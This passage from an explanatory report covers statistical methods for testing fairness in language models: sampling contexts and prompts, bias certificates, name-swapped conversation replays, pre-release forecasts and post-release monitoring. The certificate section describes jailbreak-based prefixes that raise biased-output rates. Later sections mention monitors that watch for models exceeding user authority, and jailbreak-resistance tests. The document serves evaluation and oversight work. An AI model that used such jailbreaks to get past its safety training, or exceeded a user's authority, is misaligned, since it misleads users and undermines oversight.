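| 10 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.011 |

The total number of prompts is the same, so the error from prompts is the same, and the difference comes from the number of contexts. Even with unlimited prompts per context, testing 10 contexts would leave a standard error of 0.032, because more prompts improve the estimates for those 10 contexts but add no information about the others.

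In practice, σ_c may be smaller than 0.10. When Basu and Chakraborty varied the country and year in their prompts, DeepSeek v3.2's average stereotype rate ranged from 60.0% to 76.3% across 60 combinations. If the rates follow a bell curve, that range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.035. The two standard errors would then be 0.012 and 0.006, so spreading the prompts over more contexts would still halve the standard error.

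New contexts usually cost more than new prompts, since someone has to collect local data and decide what counts as fair. If a context costs C and a prompt costs c, the most efficient number of prompts per context is

(σ_p / σ_c) × √(C/c)

With the original figures and a context that costs 100 times as much as a prompt, this is 5 × 10 = 50 prompts. A tester who also wants a reliable result for each context would need more.

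Better prompt design cannot make up for testing too few contexts. *Compared to What?* describes recent methods that use the same random draws to generate the answers to both prompts in a counterfactual pair, so the answers no longer differ because of chance in the model's wording. This reduces the error from prompts but leaves the error from contexts unchanged.

### Certifying counterfactual bias

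Some researchers calculate this kind of bound for a precisely described collection of prompts and call the result a certificate. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, do it in four steps:

1. Write versions of a prompt that differ only in the social group, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man's profession and the same request about a woman's.
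2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of every version.
3. Get the model's answer to each version, and have a program decide whether the answers differ in a biased way.
4. Repeat with 50 independently drawn prefixes, and use the number of unbiased results to calculate a range for the true probability.

The certificate bounds

Pr[D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0], with the set P₁, …, Pₛ drawn from Δ

where L is the model, D is the bias detector, which gives 0 for an unbiased set of answers, and Δ is the distribution of prompt sets.

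The researchers tried three kinds of prefix. The first is a string of random tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The second is a jailbreak, a text that people use to get around a model's safety training, with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted and some tokens changed at random. The third is a jailbreak with noise added to the numbers that represent it inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights.

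The range comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which includes every probability of an unbiased result that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. The method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, for 95% confidence overall. When all 50 results are unbiased, the lower end is the probability p that solves p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which is about 0.93. The best possible result from 50 samples is therefore "between 93% and 100% unbiased". Certifying at least 99% would take nearly 370 samples, all unbiased.

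This table gives results for prompts about men's and women's professions. The ranges are averages over 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Certified range, random prefix | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
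| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

A fixed set of prompts would have missed most of this bias. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak unchanged, but its average range with the altered versions implies a 4% to 20% chance of a biased result.

Newer models have since replaced these, but the method's limits remain. Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes, so a certificate about professions is no guarantee about housing, or even about a different sentence on professions. The prefixes may also be unlike those in real use, since few recruiters begin a request with a jailbreak. The certificate bounds how often the detector reports no bias, which may differ from how often people would see none, because the detector agreed with people's judgement in only 76% of cases. The detector also counts refusals as unbiased. Each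 range has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so as many as a dozen of the 250 might be.

Developers can replace the prefixes with prompts that are common in their own field. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The programmer builds a network of related items and gives each a weight, and the program samples prompts from it independently. This makes it easier for an auditor to see what a certificate covers. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a certificate for a mixture of 90% English and 10% Portuguese résumés may be of little use to a hospital in Lisbon.

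### Real conversations as the source

A provider can sample prompts from its usage records instead of inventing a distribution. Eloundou and colleagues started with 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written between late 2023 and early January 2024. They replayed the first message of each chat in six OpenAI models, changing the user's name. GPT-4o then compared the answers without being told which name went with each.

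Chatbots answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of answers can look stereotyped by accident. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering. In another quarter, the reverse happens, so the net rate is 0.

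Across random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% on requests to write a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. An overall average can hide a problem like this. If stories made up 1% of prompts, a 2% rate on them would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average. The 66 tasks the researchers examined separately covered about 30% of prompts, so a high rate in some less common task could have gone unnoticed.

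The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only at 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

Privacy limits who can do this research and how. OpenAI used only chats for which its rules permitted the analysis, removed personal information, and relied on GPT-4o so that fewer people would read private messages. The human raters saw only chats from public collections. Outsiders can apply the method to other conversations but cannot repeat the study on the same private chats.

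Chat records also rarely include a user's gender or race. Researchers can assign names to users instead, but this covers only the groups that names suggest, which in this study were two genders and four racial groups. Swapping names also leaves the message unchanged, so if women and men ask for career advice in different words, and the model responds to the words, the test will not reveal it. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with limited English, a difference their method would miss.

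The study measures first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person typing. When a recruiter pastes résumés into ChatGPT, the test changes the recruiter's name but not the applicants' names, so the results are weak evidence about fairness in hiring.

Researchers who have information about the users can look for other differences. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) grouped users by depression, anxiety and loneliness scores, attachment to the chatbot, and demographics. GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users significantly fewer follow-up questions when they expressed distress about outside events. Demographic differences were smaller. On the companion services Character.AI and Replika, the topic affected responses more than who the user was. A provider that compared responses only across users' names would have missed the difference between high-risk users and others.

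### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

Old conversations can also help predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's final answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated system labels the new answers, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of how common that fault will be after release. OpenAI can later compare the forecast with the actual rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether faults would become more or less common 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

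OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with the largest model, Sol, would break the company's harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and compared the results with that model's real rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly for rare faults.

These forecasts concern content that breaks OpenAI's rules. They don't cover differences between groups, which are harder to measure at such low rates. If the harassment rate were 8.6 per 100,000 turns for one group and twice that for another, a tester would need about 270,000 turns from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also need to know each user's group.

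The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in use over time can make the forecasts wrong. People may also use a more capable model in ways that nobody tried with its predecessor, and the old conversations contain no examples of these.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the provider or deployer can sample the contexts where the system is actually used. This is sequential sampling, in which the tester repeatedly decides, as data arrive, whether they justify an alarm. Ordinary significance tests do not suit repeated decisions. An employer that tests for a gap every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system is fair.

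One solution is to keep a running total of how far each week's gap exceeds an acceptable level:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's gap − 5)

Suppose a résumé screener normally has a gap of about 2 percentage points, and the employer wants to know if it rises to 8. Each week, the employer subtracts 5, the halfway point, from the measured gap and adds the result to a running total. The employer investigates when the total passes 12.

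| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in pass rates (points) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no single week's gap is extraordinary. With 260 applicants per group and a pass rate near 30%, chance makes the weekly gap vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. At that level of variation, this rule gives a false alarm roughly once in nine years and detects a lasting rise to 8 points in about five weeks.

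A second alarm should respond to new kinds of use. The provider can turn each request into an embedding and measure its distance from the nearest request in the tests. If many requests start to fall far from any tested one, the provider can examine them and run a fairness test for that use. This alarm has to scan all the traffic, because a random sample could miss a use that makes up only a small share of it. If a hospital sends 100 requests a day to a service that handles 100 million, a random daily sample of 10,000 would include one of the hospital's requests about once every 100 days.

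According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI already monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and this monitoring uses significant computing power. The monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding the user's authority, which can show up in a single session, whereas discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. A provider could make such comparisons by replaying a sample of new requests with different names, as Eloundou and colleagues did with old ones.

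Scanning requests cannot show what people do with the answers, so deployers also need to monitor their own use, as Raman and colleagues recommend.

### The average context and the worst one

Testers can sample contexts to estimate the average gap between groups, or search for the context where the system does worst. Suppose the gap is 1 point in 990 of 1,000 contexts and 30 points in the other 10. The average is 1.29 points, which seems harmless. A random sample of 50 contexts would miss all 10 bad ones about 60% of the time, while a good search might find one quickly.

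A random sample supports a claim about how common unfairness is in the source it was drawn from, but a search for unfair cases supports only the claim that a gap of a certain size exists somewhere. Alexander and colleagues searched for scenarios in which an AI agent's choices differed between groups, and they say their collection does not establish how common or how harmful such differences are.

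A model can show little bias in typical use and more when prompts are emotionally charged. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI had found 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Fox News' *'Capitalism at its best'* added that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias, but that emotionally charged prompts could produce moderate bias. The 0.01% figure is more useful to a newspaper that wants to know how often readers will meet slanted answers, while the result for charged prompts matters more to a campaign group whose members mostly ask such questions.

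Whether testers find a failure depends on how hard they look. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that resists 99% of attempts would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. The company notes in the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The largest measured gap can also be higher than the true gap. If the true gap is 2 points in each of 100 contexts, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured gap will typically be about 15 points. The tester should repeat the test in the context with the largest measured gap, using new prompts, before reporting a figure.

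A random sample can also support a limited claim about bad contexts. A tester who accurately measures 59 random contexts and finds no gap above 6 points can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of contexts in the source have a larger one. If more than 5% did, the chance of drawing none of them in 59 tries would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. To learn how large the gaps in that 5% might be, the tester would have to search for those contexts.
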